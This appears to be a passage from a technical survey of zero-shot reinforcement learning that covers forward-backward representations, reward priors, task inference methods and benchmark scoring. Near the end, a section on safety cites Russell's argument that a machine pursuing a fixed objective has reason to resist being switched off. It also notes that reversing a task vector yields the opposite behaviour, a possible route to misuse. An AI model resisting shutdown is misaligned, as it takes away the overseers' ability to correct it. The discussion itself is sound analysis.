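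The method does not guarantee optimal behavior. F(s, a)·z is the Q-value of the policy that collected the data, so the agent picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. In the three-room example this choice is still optimal, because the agent has no decisions to make after the first action. It can be suboptimal if we add a lobby where the agent chooses between entering the hub and going to room D for a reward of 0.6. If the collector took the four hub actions equally often, the hub's value is the average of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, which is 0.425. The agent therefore goes to D, although entering the hub and taking action 4 would have returned 0.7.

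The loss can be much larger in long tasks. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, each step offers four choices, only one sequence of ten actions leads to a certain state, and the data come from random actions. Reaching that state gives a reward of 1, while a different first action gives 0.01 immediately and ends the episode. After the right first action, a random policy completes the sequence with probability 1 in 262,144, so that action's Q-value is about 0.000004. A one-step FB agent therefore takes the 0.01 and misses almost all of the available reward. Without the smaller reward, it would complete the sequence, because the right action would have the highest Q-value at every step.

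Data collected by a skilled policy reduce the problem, since that policy's Q-values are closer to the optimal ones. But such data don't solve the problem of dimensions, because the successor measure of a single policy already has full rank. Zheng and colleagues also found that increasing d didn't consistently improve one-step FB's performance.

One-step FB can still be a useful starting point for further training. On the two tasks where Zheng and colleagues tried this, training from its policies was on average 40% more sample-efficient than training from FB's.

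### Objectives that no reward can express

"All rewards" also doesn't include the first section's objective of spreading time evenly over the rooms. Standard FB may learn only deterministic policies, and the best deterministic policy for that objective chooses action 3, which never visits B.

Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, extend FB to general utilities, meaning any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. Their method, soft FB, adds a bonus for acting randomly, measured by the entropy of the policy in each state. The learned policies then choose actions with probability

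π_z(a | s) ∝ exp(F(s, a, z)·z + expected entropy bonus).

With such a bonus, every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward. For example, the agent divides its time evenly over the three rooms if it takes actions 1 to 4 in the hub with probabilities of about 0.10, 0.18, 0.47 and 0.25. This policy is optimal when the reward for each action in the hub is the logarithm of its probability, or about −2.3, −1.7, −0.8 and −1.4. The exponential then turns these rewards back into the probabilities.

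Bagatella and colleagues prove two results for exact training. For every reward, soft FB contains the policy that is best once the entropy bonus is included. For every general utility and every ε above zero, some task vector gives a policy within ε of the best one, but there is no counterpart to z = E[r·B] for finding that vector.

The agent therefore has to search for a task vector. Soft FB rescales the task vectors to fit inside a ball. The vector at the center produces uniformly random actions, and the policies become more deterministic towards the surface. In the main experiments, the agent drew 1,024 vectors, estimated which states and actions each vector's policy would visit, and kept the vector that scored best on the objective. The agent can estimate the visits from F·B, but a separate generative model trained to sample future states was more accurate.

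The first tests used an environment much like the three rooms, except that the agent chooses a point in a plane and stays there. With the generative model, the average scores over three runs were:

| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Explore as evenly as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Maximize a reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
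| Do well under uncertainty (robust objective) | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The constrained result varied widely between runs, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to above 1. On simulated robots, soft FB matched standard FB on ordinary rewards when the entropy bonus was small. On an exploration task with a two-legged walker, soft FB raised the entropy of the visited states from 12.6 to 14.0. The entropy of states and actions together rose from 9.9 to 18.0, but a measure that includes actions inherently favors random policies.

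Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that covering all stochastic policies would require infinite-dimensional task vectors, so a practical agent learns a narrower set of policies. The search also means that each new objective takes more computation than a new reward does in standard FB, so the method doesn't meet Di Ventura and colleagues' strict standard of instant extraction.

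## Choosing the rewards to practise on

An agent that trains one network for many task vectors has to draw those vectors from some distribution. If the vectors have few dimensions, the agent also has to treat some different rewards as the same. Both the distribution and the number of dimensions favor some rewards over others. A reward prior is the distribution of rewards that an agent prepares for, whether a designer specified it or the training method implies it.

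### Letting the agent propose its own tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Normally someone has to design the training tasks, and the agent does best on new tasks that resemble them. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the designer with skill discovery:

1. Run DIAYN and keep only its discriminator, which assigns a probability D(z | s) to skill z in state s.
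2. Draw a z at random and define a practice task with the reward log D(z | s).
3. Train on many such tasks with MAML, a method that looks for initial network weights from which a little training on a new task goes a long way.

Gupta and colleagues argue that this can work despite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. They point out that the tasks all share one environment, so the agent can learn its dynamics in advance. This helps because an agent that already knows how to reach every state only has to find out which one is rewarded. But the dynamics don't determine which rewards are likely, so the agent still has to decide which states to try first.

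### When it is best to propose goals evenly

Gupta and colleagues work out the best way to look when the reward is 1 for ending an episode in an unknown goal state and 0 otherwise. The learner follows one exploration policy until it happens to reach the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If the policy ends in state s with probability ρ(s), finding a goal there takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average. For goals with probabilities p(s), the expected search time is

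Σ p(s)/ρ(s).

If the designer knows p, the best ρ(s) is proportional to the square root of p(s). With two possible goals that have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the agent should end in the more likely one 75% of the time. The search then takes 1.6 episodes on average, compared with 2 if the agent tries both equally often. If p is unknown and could be anything, the worst case is a goal in the state the agent visits least. Visiting all states equally often therefore minimizes the worst-case search time, which is ten episodes on average when there are ten states.

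Skill discovery can supply these evenly spread goals. If the environment is deterministic and a skill can end in any chosen state, mutual information between skill and final state is highest when each skill ends in a single state and the skills together cover all states equally. There must also be enough skills, since 20 skills give at most 20 tasks.

In the three-room example, the outcomes of actions 3 and 4 are random, and the result no longer holds. The skills that maximize mutual information end in A, B and C with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. A learner optimized for goals in these proportions visits C 20% of the time, so it needs five episodes on average to find a goal there. A learner that took action 2 a third of the time and action 3 otherwise would visit all three rooms equally often and need three episodes on average to find a goal in any of them.

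The analysis also assumes that the learner does not remember which states it has already tried. MAML meets this condition because it makes no update until it receives some reward. An agent with memory could try ten equally likely goal states one at a time and find the goal in 5.5 episodes on average.

To go beyond goals, Gupta and colleagues consider tasks that reward the agent only if it reproduces one particular trajectory in full. The strategy with the lowest worst-case regret is again to try all trajectories equally often. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an agent that picks every action uniformly at random already does this, so an untrained agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret. That regret is still enormous, because even with four actions and ten steps, there are about a million trajectories. Gupta and colleagues use these tasks to derive a bound for ordinary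 rewards, but acknowledge that the bound is generally loose.

### Which tasks a discriminator excludes

A discriminator's score depends only on the current state, so it can't reward doing things in a certain order. It also excludes many rewards that do depend only on the state. As before, ρ_z is the occupancy of skill z, p(z) its probability and m the skills' average occupancy. With a perfect discriminator, the expected score of a policy with occupancy ρ on task z is

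log p(z) + KL(ρ ‖ m) − KL(ρ ‖ ρ_z).

When mutual information is at its maximum, no policy is farther from m than the skills are, so skill z makes the middle term as large as possible. It is also the only occupancy that makes the last term zero. The best policy for each proposed task is therefore a skill, and the vertices that skill discovery misses, such as action 4 in the three rooms, are never optimal for a practice task.

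The early experiments were still encouraging. Gupta and colleagues tested a point moving in a plane, a simulated two-legged runner that had to reach target speeds and a four-legged robot that had to reach target positions. Their agent learned new tasks faster than one trained from scratch, one pretrained to seek novelty or one that started from the best DIAYN skill. With the point and the runner, it eventually matched an agent trained on suitable tasks chosen by hand, but it fell behind with the four-legged robot. Rewards from a discriminator with random weights also helped in two of the three environments, so some of the benefit came simply from practising varied tasks. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the proposed tasks during training and gave the agent only images.

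### The prior inside successor features

Successor features also have an implicit reward prior, which Ollivier makes explicit by considering rewards that share a task vector. The agent follows the same policy for all of them, and because return is linear in the reward, its average return over these rewards equals its return on their average. The best policy for a task vector is therefore the optimal policy for the average of all rewards that produce it.

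A successor-feature agent instead follows the optimal policy for the fitted reward φ·z. Ollivier proves that the fitted reward equals this average if rewards are white noise, with each state's reward drawn independently from a normal distribution that has mean zero and a larger variance where data are scarce. For other priors, such as single random goals, the fitted reward generally differs from the average.

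The mean of zero can affect which action the agent takes. Suppose the features are "in A" and "in B", and the reward is 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B. The fit sets the reward in C to zero, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 0.3. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best guess for C is 0.5, and action 4 returns 0.38 on average. Subtracting 0.5 from all rewards before the fit would lead the agent to action 4 without any retraining.

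Given a prior, an agent can also learn which features are best for it. For any Gaussian prior, Ollivier shows that the average return over rewards is

E[φ(s)·z] / (1 − γ),

where s is a state that π_z visits and z comes from a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the features' own. Training alternates between improving π_z for the reward φ·z and increasing φ·z in the states that π_z visits. This is almost the same as VISR, a 2019 method that its inventors derived from mutual information, so VISR nearly maximizes average return under white noise.

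Features that are optimal for white-noise rewards can be strange. Suppose an agent has a single feature and equal data on each of 100 states, and can go straight to any state and stay there. If the feature is 1 in half of the states and −1 in the others, the agent can tell which half has the higher average reward. Going there gains only about 0.08 standard deviations of the reward, because averaging over 50 independent rewards leaves little difference between the halves. If the feature is instead 1 in one state, −1 in another and 0 elsewhere, the agent picks the better of those two states and gains 0.56. Picking the best of all 100 states would gain 2.5.

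Ollivier proves that such a two-state feature is optimal for any Gaussian prior when the agent can reach every state and stay there, and γ is close to 1. If the prior gives nearby states similar rewards, the optimal feature still uses two states, but they are farther apart. People rarely want an agent that ignores 98 states out of 100, so white noise poorly describes the rewards they will ask for. If the rewards are instead single random goals, a feature needs a different value in every state to identify the goal. Ollivier therefore suggests mixing priors, which only requires alternating between their training steps, but says it is unclear how much this helps.

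### The best features for an agent that stays close to its data

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the best features explicitly for an agent that must stay close to a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. The agent pays a penalty of T times the KL divergence from that policy at every step. It chooses each action with probability proportional to

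π₀(a | s) exp(Q̂(s, a)/T),

where π₀ is the reference policy and Q̂ is its estimated Q-value under the new reward. The result is accurate up to an error of order 1/T², so it applies when the penalty is strong.

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice in the same state. Ollivier proves that the loss from an imperfect Q̂ is proportional to the squared error in the advantages. The best features are therefore the rewards that produce the largest advantages for their size. A part of the reward that the agent's choices can't affect doesn't change the advantages, so ignoring it causes no loss.

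These features are the same for white noise, single random goals and several goals with random positive or negative weights. This is because the gain from a set of features depends on the reward only through averages of products of rewards, which are nearly the same in all three families. For both white noise and single goals, the product of the rewards in two different states is zero on average, and the average squared reward in a state is one over its share of the data. Several weighted goals differ from this only by a scale factor and a constant reward, which gives no action an advantage over another. The agreement therefore doesn't extend to priors in which neighboring states tend to have similar rewards, although Ollivier takes it as a sign that the result is robust.

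In the three-room example, suppose the agent returns to the hub after each visit to a room and the reference policy takes all four actions equally often. The single feature that works best on average for rewards on rooms is about −1.03 in A, 1 in B and −0.05 in C. It achieves 74% of the gain possible with more features, but the agent hardly responds to a reward in C.

The best features also depend on the discount factor γ. When γ is close to 1, they capture differences between distant parts of the environment, and when it is close to 0, they capture differences between actions in the same state. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning them. The average squared Bellman error, a common training error that measures how inconsistent predicted values are from one step to the next, can't identify them either, because it depends only on the number of features. With ten states, four actions and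 three features, it is 37 for any choice of features.

### Random functions as practice rewards

Designers can also choose the prior explicitly. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) draw practice rewards in equal parts from single goals, random linear functions of the state and small neural networks with random weights. They label a sample of states with the reward, and an encoder turns these labelled states into a task vector. A decoder then predicts the reward in other states from that vector. Once the encoder is accurate, they freeze it and train a policy that takes the task vector as an input.

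The task vector need not be a linear function of the reward, so the agent isn't limited to rewards that are weighted sums of features. But the encoder works only if rewards have some structure. If the reward is white noise, the rewards in the sampled states contain no information about the rewards in other states, so the decoder cannot predict them. Frans and colleagues accept this limitation and train on reward functions that range from smooth to sharply localized.

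Their agent matched or beat earlier methods at moving a simulated robot through a maze, operating a kitchen with a robot arm and controlling the bodies in ExORL. Earlier methods did well on goals or on more structured rewards, but not both. Ollivier notes in the paper on the zero-shot loss that nobody knows how sensitive such results are to the choice of random networks.

### Taking practice tasks from the data

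Many zero-shot agents train on task vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this makes most practice tasks uninformative. For a random task vector of length one in d dimensions, the variance of returns between policies is on average 1/d times the total variance of their successor features. If behavior varies in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.1 for d = 50 and 0.005 for d = 1,000, so good and bad policies have nearly the same return.

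The proof is correct for vectors of length one, but multiplying all rewards by √d would cancel the effect without changing any optimal policy. Small differences in return are a problem only if training errors don't shrink with them. The evidence against uniform sampling is therefore mainly experimental.

Bendib and colleagues cut random pieces out of recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features along each piece and scale the result to length one. Of all task vectors of that length, this one gives the piece its highest return. They fit a smooth distribution to 10,000 such vectors and draw practice tasks from it. In tests on ExORL data with several kinds of features, the method improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average. The table shows scores for different ways of drawing task vectors:

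| Source of task vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Pieces of trajectories | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Smooth distribution fitted to pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Using whole trajectories worked badly for the quadruped, probably because it often falls and can't get up, so most of the trajectory shows failure. Adding uniform tasks to the fitted distribution mostly lowered scores. With 750 or more dimensions, agents trained on uniform tasks failed almost completely on the cheetah and the walker, while the new method's performance remained fairly stable.

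The test tasks were standing, walking, running, jumping and flipping, which resemble movements in the data. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect behavior that is possible but rare in the recordings. It may also neglect penalties, because if every feature is zero or positive, every task vector from the data is too, and the agent never practises avoiding anything.

Applying these priors to the three rooms shows what each one prepares the agent for. The table lists how often each action is the best response to a practice reward:

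| Practice rewards | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of a perfect discriminator | 33% | 44% | 22% | 0% |
| A single room, chosen evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Independent normal rewards, same variance in each room | 33% | 33% | 19% | 14% |
| Equal mix of the previous two rows | 33% | 33% | 26% | 7% |
| The room reached in a recorded episode, with all actions equally common | 37.5% | 40% | 22.5% | 0% |

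The last row leaves out the smoothing step, which could add task vectors between those for B and C. An agent may still take action 4 when it should, because networks generalize between task vectors. But if action 4 is never the best response for any reward the agent practises on, training gives little reason to expect this.

### Combining supplied rewards with reward-free training

Sometimes designers can write down a few rewards but not all the ones they will need. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised meta-learning, which trains on the rewards they can write down, with behavioral foundation models, which train without them. The test environment, ColorGrid, is a grid of cells with different rewards, arranged differently in each version.

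Supervised meta-learning needed many arrangements and many reward functions to do well on new combinations. With few training rewards, it overfitted to them. Behavioral foundation models could adapt to new rewards in a single arrangement but failed when trained on more than one. A model that can't distinguish the arrangements learns a compromise between them.

To fix this, Grigsby and colleagues trained a separate network to infer the current dynamics from recent experience. They also tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded movements. A model trained under constant conditions had a tracking error of 117. Training under varied wind and gravity raised the error to 133, and adding the inferred dynamics lowered it to 122.

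Their full method, MetaBFM, trains one policy to maximize

(1 − α) Q_SF + α Q_R.

Q_SF is the value of a random task vector's reward. Q_R is the value of a mixture of supplied rewards, with weight β, and an exploration bonus, with weight 1 − β. The policy receives α and β as inputs, so a user can change them after training. Setting both to 1 gives supervised meta-learning, both to 0 gives reward-free behavior, and α to 1 with β at 0 gives exploration.

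In one experiment, a simulated walker trained on 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, with walking as the only supplied reward. With α and β at 1, MetaBFM walked about as well as an agent trained only by supervised meta-learning. The supervised agent failed when the reward was for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. With α and β at 0, MetaBFM kept improving on these tasks over many episodes, although it walked forward less well. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, MetaBFM matched supervised meta-learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on all five held-out tasks in both modes, although it could still learn to move to new target positions.

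The hybrid therefore covers more rewards, but it still has a prior over rewards. Grigsby and colleagues note that behavioral foundation models now commonly draw task vectors from the features of recently visited states, which implicitly prepares them for reaching single goals. The user also has to judge whether a new reward is close enough to the supplied ones to use the supervised setting.

### A procedure for choosing and stating a reward prior

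No source above gives a complete procedure, but their results suggest this one:

1. *Define the possible rewards.* State which quantities they can depend on, their range and their average. Say whether they can include penalties, and whether they can depend on actions or on the order of events.
2. *Choose families and weights.* Include single goals, smooth rewards and combinations if users may ask for them. If some real tasks are known, add them without removing the rest.
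3. *Draw sample rewards and find the best behavior for each.* In a small environment, planning gives the exact answer. In a large one, the designer can compare recorded behaviors or train on a few of the samples. If a useful behavior is never best, change the prior.
4. *Check what the task vector loses.* Encode each sample reward, reconstruct it and look for rewards that differ in important ways but get nearly the same vector.
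5. *Publish the prior with the agent.* Include the distribution and scaling of task vectors, the dataset, the discount factor and the known exclusions. The dataset belongs in the description because white noise, random goals and behavioral task sampling all depend on it.

For the three rooms, the statement could read: "Rewards depend only on the room. Half of the practice rewards are 1 in one room, chosen evenly, and 0 elsewhere. The other half have an independent value between 0 and 1 in each room. Action 4 is best for about 7% of them. The agent has not practised rewards that depend on the action taken or on time spent in the hub."

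## Giving the pretrained agent its reward

After pretraining, a user still has to tell the agent what the task is. Task inference turns the user's description of a reward into a task vector z. For agents built on successor features or FB representations, this usually takes only some arithmetic, but a poor task vector can keep the agent from using much of what it has learned.

### From a description to a task vector

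| What the user has | How the agent gets z |
|---|---|
| A formula for the reward | Compute the reward of stored states, then fit z to the results |
| States with reward labels | Fit z to the labels |
| A goal state g | Set z = B(g) |
| A demonstration | Average B over the states in the recording |
| Only a reward signal while acting | Try different task vectors and watch the rewards |

When the task is given as a demonstration, the task vector can change as the agent moves. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) have a simulated humanoid imitate recorded movements by recomputing the task vector at every step as the average of B over the next few recorded states.

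When a user combines goals by adding their vectors, the agent gives more weight to goals that are rarer in the training data. Setting z = B(g) corresponds to a reward of 1/μ(g) at the goal, where μ(g) is the goal's share of the data. With one goal, the size of the reward doesn't matter. But if a user adds the vectors of two goals that make up 40% and 10% of the data, the agent treats the rarer one as four times as valuable. Touati and Ollivier include an adjustable weight for forbidden states partly for this reason.

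### Least squares and its errors

With a formula or labels, the standard method is least squares. It picks the z for which φ(s)·z is closest to the reward on average over the labelled states:

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The inverse matrix corrects for features that overlap or differ in size. For FB agents, the result is the same as in the earlier formula, z = E[r·B], if the labelled states follow the same distribution as the training data.

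Take one feature per room in the three-room example and a reward of 0 in A, 0.5 in B and 1 in C. If each room supplies a third of the labels, E[φφᵀ] has 1/3 along its diagonal and E[φr] is (0, 1/6, 1/3), so z = (0, 0.5, 1). Other labels can give a worse answer:

| Labels | Formula | z | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third from each room | Either | 0, 0.5, 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| None from C | Least squares | 0, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
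| 20% A, 60% B, 20% C | Least squares | 0, 0.5, 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 20% A, 60% B, 20% C | E[r·B], trained on equal shares | 0, 0.9, 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the matrix has no inverse. The usual fix, a small penalty on large weights, sets the weight for C to zero.

Noisy labels are a problem when there are few of them. If each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, an agent with one label per room picks the wrong action about 32% of the time. With four labels per room, this falls to about 5%.

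The agent needs more labels when features are correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is about 50 times what it would be without the correlation, so the agent needs about 50 times as many labels to estimate the weights equally well. The extra error in the weights lowers the return only if policies differ in how they trade one feature against the other.

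The mix of labels has no effect on least squares only if the features can express the reward exactly. Otherwise, least squares fits the common states at the expense of the rare ones. Asadulaev and colleagues show this with an FB agent on a ring-shaped surface, where most of the data lie near the inner edge. When they gave it rewards in the shape of a square, a cross or two circles, standard inference produced a smooth blur.

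More features don't necessarily help. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with different numbers of features on a maze task and kept the number of labels fixed. The success rate with least squares fell from 74.3% at 50 features to 9.2% at 500.

### Inference beyond least squares

A small error in the fitted reward can change the best policy, while a large one may not matter at all. Tu and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, and let M and M̂ be the expected visits of the optimal policies for r and r̂. Then

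regret ≤ ‖M̂ − M‖₁ · ‖r̂ − r‖∞,

which is the total difference in visits times the largest error in the reward. The reason is that the policy for r̂ is at least as good as any other under r̂, so whatever it loses under r must come from the difference between the two rewards. For the agent whose only features are "in A" and "in B", the fit is off by 1 in C, and the agent takes action 2 instead of 4. The visits differ by 0.4 in B and 0.4 in C, so the bound is 0.8. The real regret is 0.2.

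Nobody knows in advance which states the optimal policy will visit, so Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, instead splits the labelled states into high-reward and low-reward groups. It then adjusts z to raise the lowest predictions in the first group and lower the highest predictions in the second. A penalty with weight λ keeps the predictions close to those of least squares.

This can improve the two-feature agent's choice of action. The prediction for C is always zero, so C ranks first only if the predictions for A and B are negative. With equal numbers of labels and λ = 1, z moves from (0, 0.5) to about (−0.64, −0.36). Action 4 then has the highest score, and the agent gets 0.7. But the agent still picks action 2 if λ is much larger, and picks action 3 if λ is much smaller, and both actions return 0.5.

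On OGBench, a benchmark of mazes and object manipulation, BLS raised the average success rate across five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. It also improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind control suite, where rewards are denser. The extra computation took about a second per task. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking objective is only an empirical stand-in for matching visits, and that the best λ depends on how sparse the rewards are.

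Asadulaev and colleagues' method, ZOL, instead searches for the task vector whose policy should earn the most. An FB agent can estimate how much more often π_z visits a state-action pair than the data do:

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]·B(s, a),

where the average is over starting states and actions. Averaging w times the labelled reward over the dataset estimates the return of π_z without running it. ZOL adjusts z to increase this estimate, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the initial z.

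If the representation were exact and the labels followed the training distribution, the search could not improve on z = E[r·B]. Without the penalties and other adjustments, the estimate it maximizes is proportional to the average of F(s₀, a₀, z)·E[r·B], and Touati and Ollivier prove that this z already maximizes that average. Any gain therefore comes from correcting errors in training or inference. Asadulaev and colleagues report that the average score on 16 ExORL tasks rose from 592.5 to 627.2. When Tu and colleagues ran ZOL on OGBench, its average success rate was 40.2%, compared with 40.8% for least squares, although it did much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

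### Finding the reward by trial and error

All of this requires labels in advance. The usual protocol uses 50,000 labelled states from the pretraining data, but a user may not have that data or may be unable to label it cheaply. In two papers, the agent collects its own labels by acting.

Both treat the choice of z as a linear bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an option whose payoff is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The agent keeps a running least-squares estimate ẑ and a matrix V, built from the visited features in the same way as Λ in Wang and colleagues' exploration method. In state s, it picks the z that maximizes

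ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)).

The first term is the return the agent expects from π_z. The second is large if π_z would visit features that the agent has seldom observed.

Suppose the agent in the three-room example has visited A and B ten times each, with rewards of 0 and 0.5, and has never seen C. Without the second term, it would choose action 2 every time and never find the reward in C. With β = 2 and room probabilities for ψ, action 4 scores 1.15 and action 2 scores 1.06, so the agent takes action 4 and has a 40% chance of discovering the reward in C.

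In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) tested this on a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and ten random rewards. The agent behaved optimally after about 100 to 150 noisy reward observations. They bound the regret by a sum of the agent's uncertainties, but do not determine how fast that sum grows. The agent explores only what its features can distinguish, so when each feature stood for a cluster of cells, it visited the clusters but ignored their far corners.

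Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, prove that the total regret over n episodes grows in proportion to d√n, ignoring logarithms, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The successor features and policies are exact.
2. The reward is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.
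3. The agent finds the exact maximum of its selection rule.
4. The features and the true task vector have bounded length.

It also covers only a version that changes z between episodes. In practice, the agent, OpTI-BFM, changes z at every step and picks the best of 128 random candidates. On 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, it needed at most five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match the agent with 50,000 labels. The version that changes z between episodes eventually did equally well.

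The same agent can follow a changing reward. Rupf and colleagues gradually raised or lowered the target speed of a simulated walker during one episode of 30,000 steps. An agent that weighted all observations equally had trouble keeping up, while one that gave less weight to old observations tracked the target better. An agent that forgot too quickly, however, never became certain enough to settle on good behavior.

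### Searching or fine-tuning after the hand-over

An agent can also start from the inferred z and improve it with experience of the real reward. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) compares searching among the pretrained policies with fine-tuning the whole policy network. The search adjusts only the task vector z, which has a few hundred numbers, instead of the network's millions of parameters.

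ReLA and LoLA both search for a better task vector, z. ReLA trains a small network to predict the part of the return that the fitted reward misses, then moves z in the direction that raises the corrected value. LoLA tries several task vectors near the current one for 100 or 250 steps, adds the pretrained estimate of later return to the reward collected, and moves z towards the vectors that scored higher. LoLA must be able to reset the environment to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

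Across 64 tasks and four kinds of pretrained models, searching improved returns by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. Fine-tuning the whole network initially reduced performance, and with a simulated humanoid it destroyed the pretrained behavior within a few updates. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA also had an initial drop in some environments.

Another experiment helps explain why inference had missed the better policies. Sikchi and colleagues trained a task vector from scratch for three million steps, using either the true reward or the fitted one. Training on offline data with the fitted reward beat standard inference, so some pretrained policies weren't optimal even for their own rewards. Training with the true reward did better still, which suggests that fitting the reward lost information.

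Adaptation doesn't improve results on every benchmark. In Tu and colleagues' OGBench tests, least squares alone gave an average success rate of 28.7%. After 20 episodes of adaptation, the average was 27.7% with LoLA and 20.8% with ReLA. Many of these tasks reward the agent only at a goal, so an agent that doesn't reach it gets little information about how to improve.

### How far ability separates from objective

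Pretraining can be separated from the reward mathematically because Q = M·r, and the successor measure M doesn't depend on the reward r. One model of the environment can therefore serve any objective. Touati and colleagues describe the aim as "controllable" agents that follow arbitrary instructions.

Reversing the sign of a reward reverses the sign of E[r·B], and an exact FB agent then does the opposite task as well as the original. In the three-room example, changing z from (0, 0.5, 1) to (0, −0.5, −1) switches the agent from action 4 to action 1, the worst action for the original reward.

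Real agents serve some objectives better than others because of gaps in their data, their reward priors and their limited features. If the features can't express the user's reward, the agent pursues the closest one they can express, without warning. If labels are available, a user can look for this mismatch by comparing the fitted reward with held-out labels.

Some designers deliberately add a preference for certain behavior. Sikchi and colleagues tested a humanoid model trained with an extra term that favored imitating human movement. They suggest that this term may keep inference from finding the best policy for a task, which would explain why adaptation helped that model most. The term makes the model's movements look natural, but it also leaves the model better suited to some rewards than to others.

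### Arguments about supplying the objective later

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An exact FB agent is a proven example within one finite environment, but it doesn't establish the thesis for minds in general or show which goals a given training process would produce.

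If the objective is a separate input, an operator can inspect, correct or replace it without retraining the agent. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) objects to machines that pursue a fixed objective with certainty, because people rarely state their objectives completely and such a machine has a reason to resist being switched off. He proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. A zero-shot agent that receives one task vector is the kind of machine Russell warns about, at least until someone changes the vector. OpTI-BFM represents uncertainty about the reward but responds to it optimistically. It goes to room C because C's reward is unknown, which is a bad rule if C might be dangerous.

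*Misuse.* *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes AI as a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use it for harm as well as good. The sign reversal above is a simple example. Leaving harmful rewards out of training doesn't prevent misuse, because pretraining uses no task rewards. A developer could restrict which task vectors users may supply, or leave dangerous behavior out of the data. Leaving out features is weaker protection, because a search with the true reward can find policies that inference missed. Touati and Ollivier don't discuss misuse, and say only that the potential impact is the same as for reinforcement learning in general.

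*Misspecified rewards.* In their work on Goodhart's law, Karwowski and colleagues show that optimizing an imperfect reward can first improve the true return and then reduce it, and they propose stopping early. A zero-shot agent directly produces the policy for the reward it was given, so there is no early stage at which to stop. However, a user can try many versions of a reward in simulation, watch the resulting behavior and revise the reward with almost no effort. This helps only with mistakes that appear in the simulation and that the user recognizes.

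## Testing a claim that an agent is ready for any reward

Developers usually support such a claim with an average score over a set of tasks. How much that average shows depends on how they chose the tasks, how much help the agent got after pretraining and what they counted as a score of 100%.

### How the standard tests work

Most tests follow the same procedure. The agent pretrains without a reward. The researchers then reveal the reward for one task, either by labelling some states or by letting the agent collect rewards as it acts, and measure the agent's return. They also train a reference agent on that reward alone and express the pretrained agent's return as a percentage of the reference agent's. The main result is the average of these percentages over all tasks.

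A reference agent that can explore freely shows what is possible in the environment, while one that learns only from the pretraining data shows what those data allow. Comparing an agent with the second kind helps separate the quality of the method from the quality of the data, and Touati and colleagues mainly use this kind. Their FB agent averaged 690 out of 1,000 on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot after training on one dataset, and 222 after training on another. The reference agent also did badly with the second dataset, so reporting the FB agent's result as a percentage of the reference agent's score hides much of the drop.

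Percentage scores also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the reference agent earns 250 over 300 steps and the pretrained agent earns 150, for a score of 60%. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it raises the score to 82%. Subtracting 0.4 instead lowers it to 23%. A tester can avoid this by subtracting a random policy's return from both agents' returns before dividing.

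### The first benchmarks

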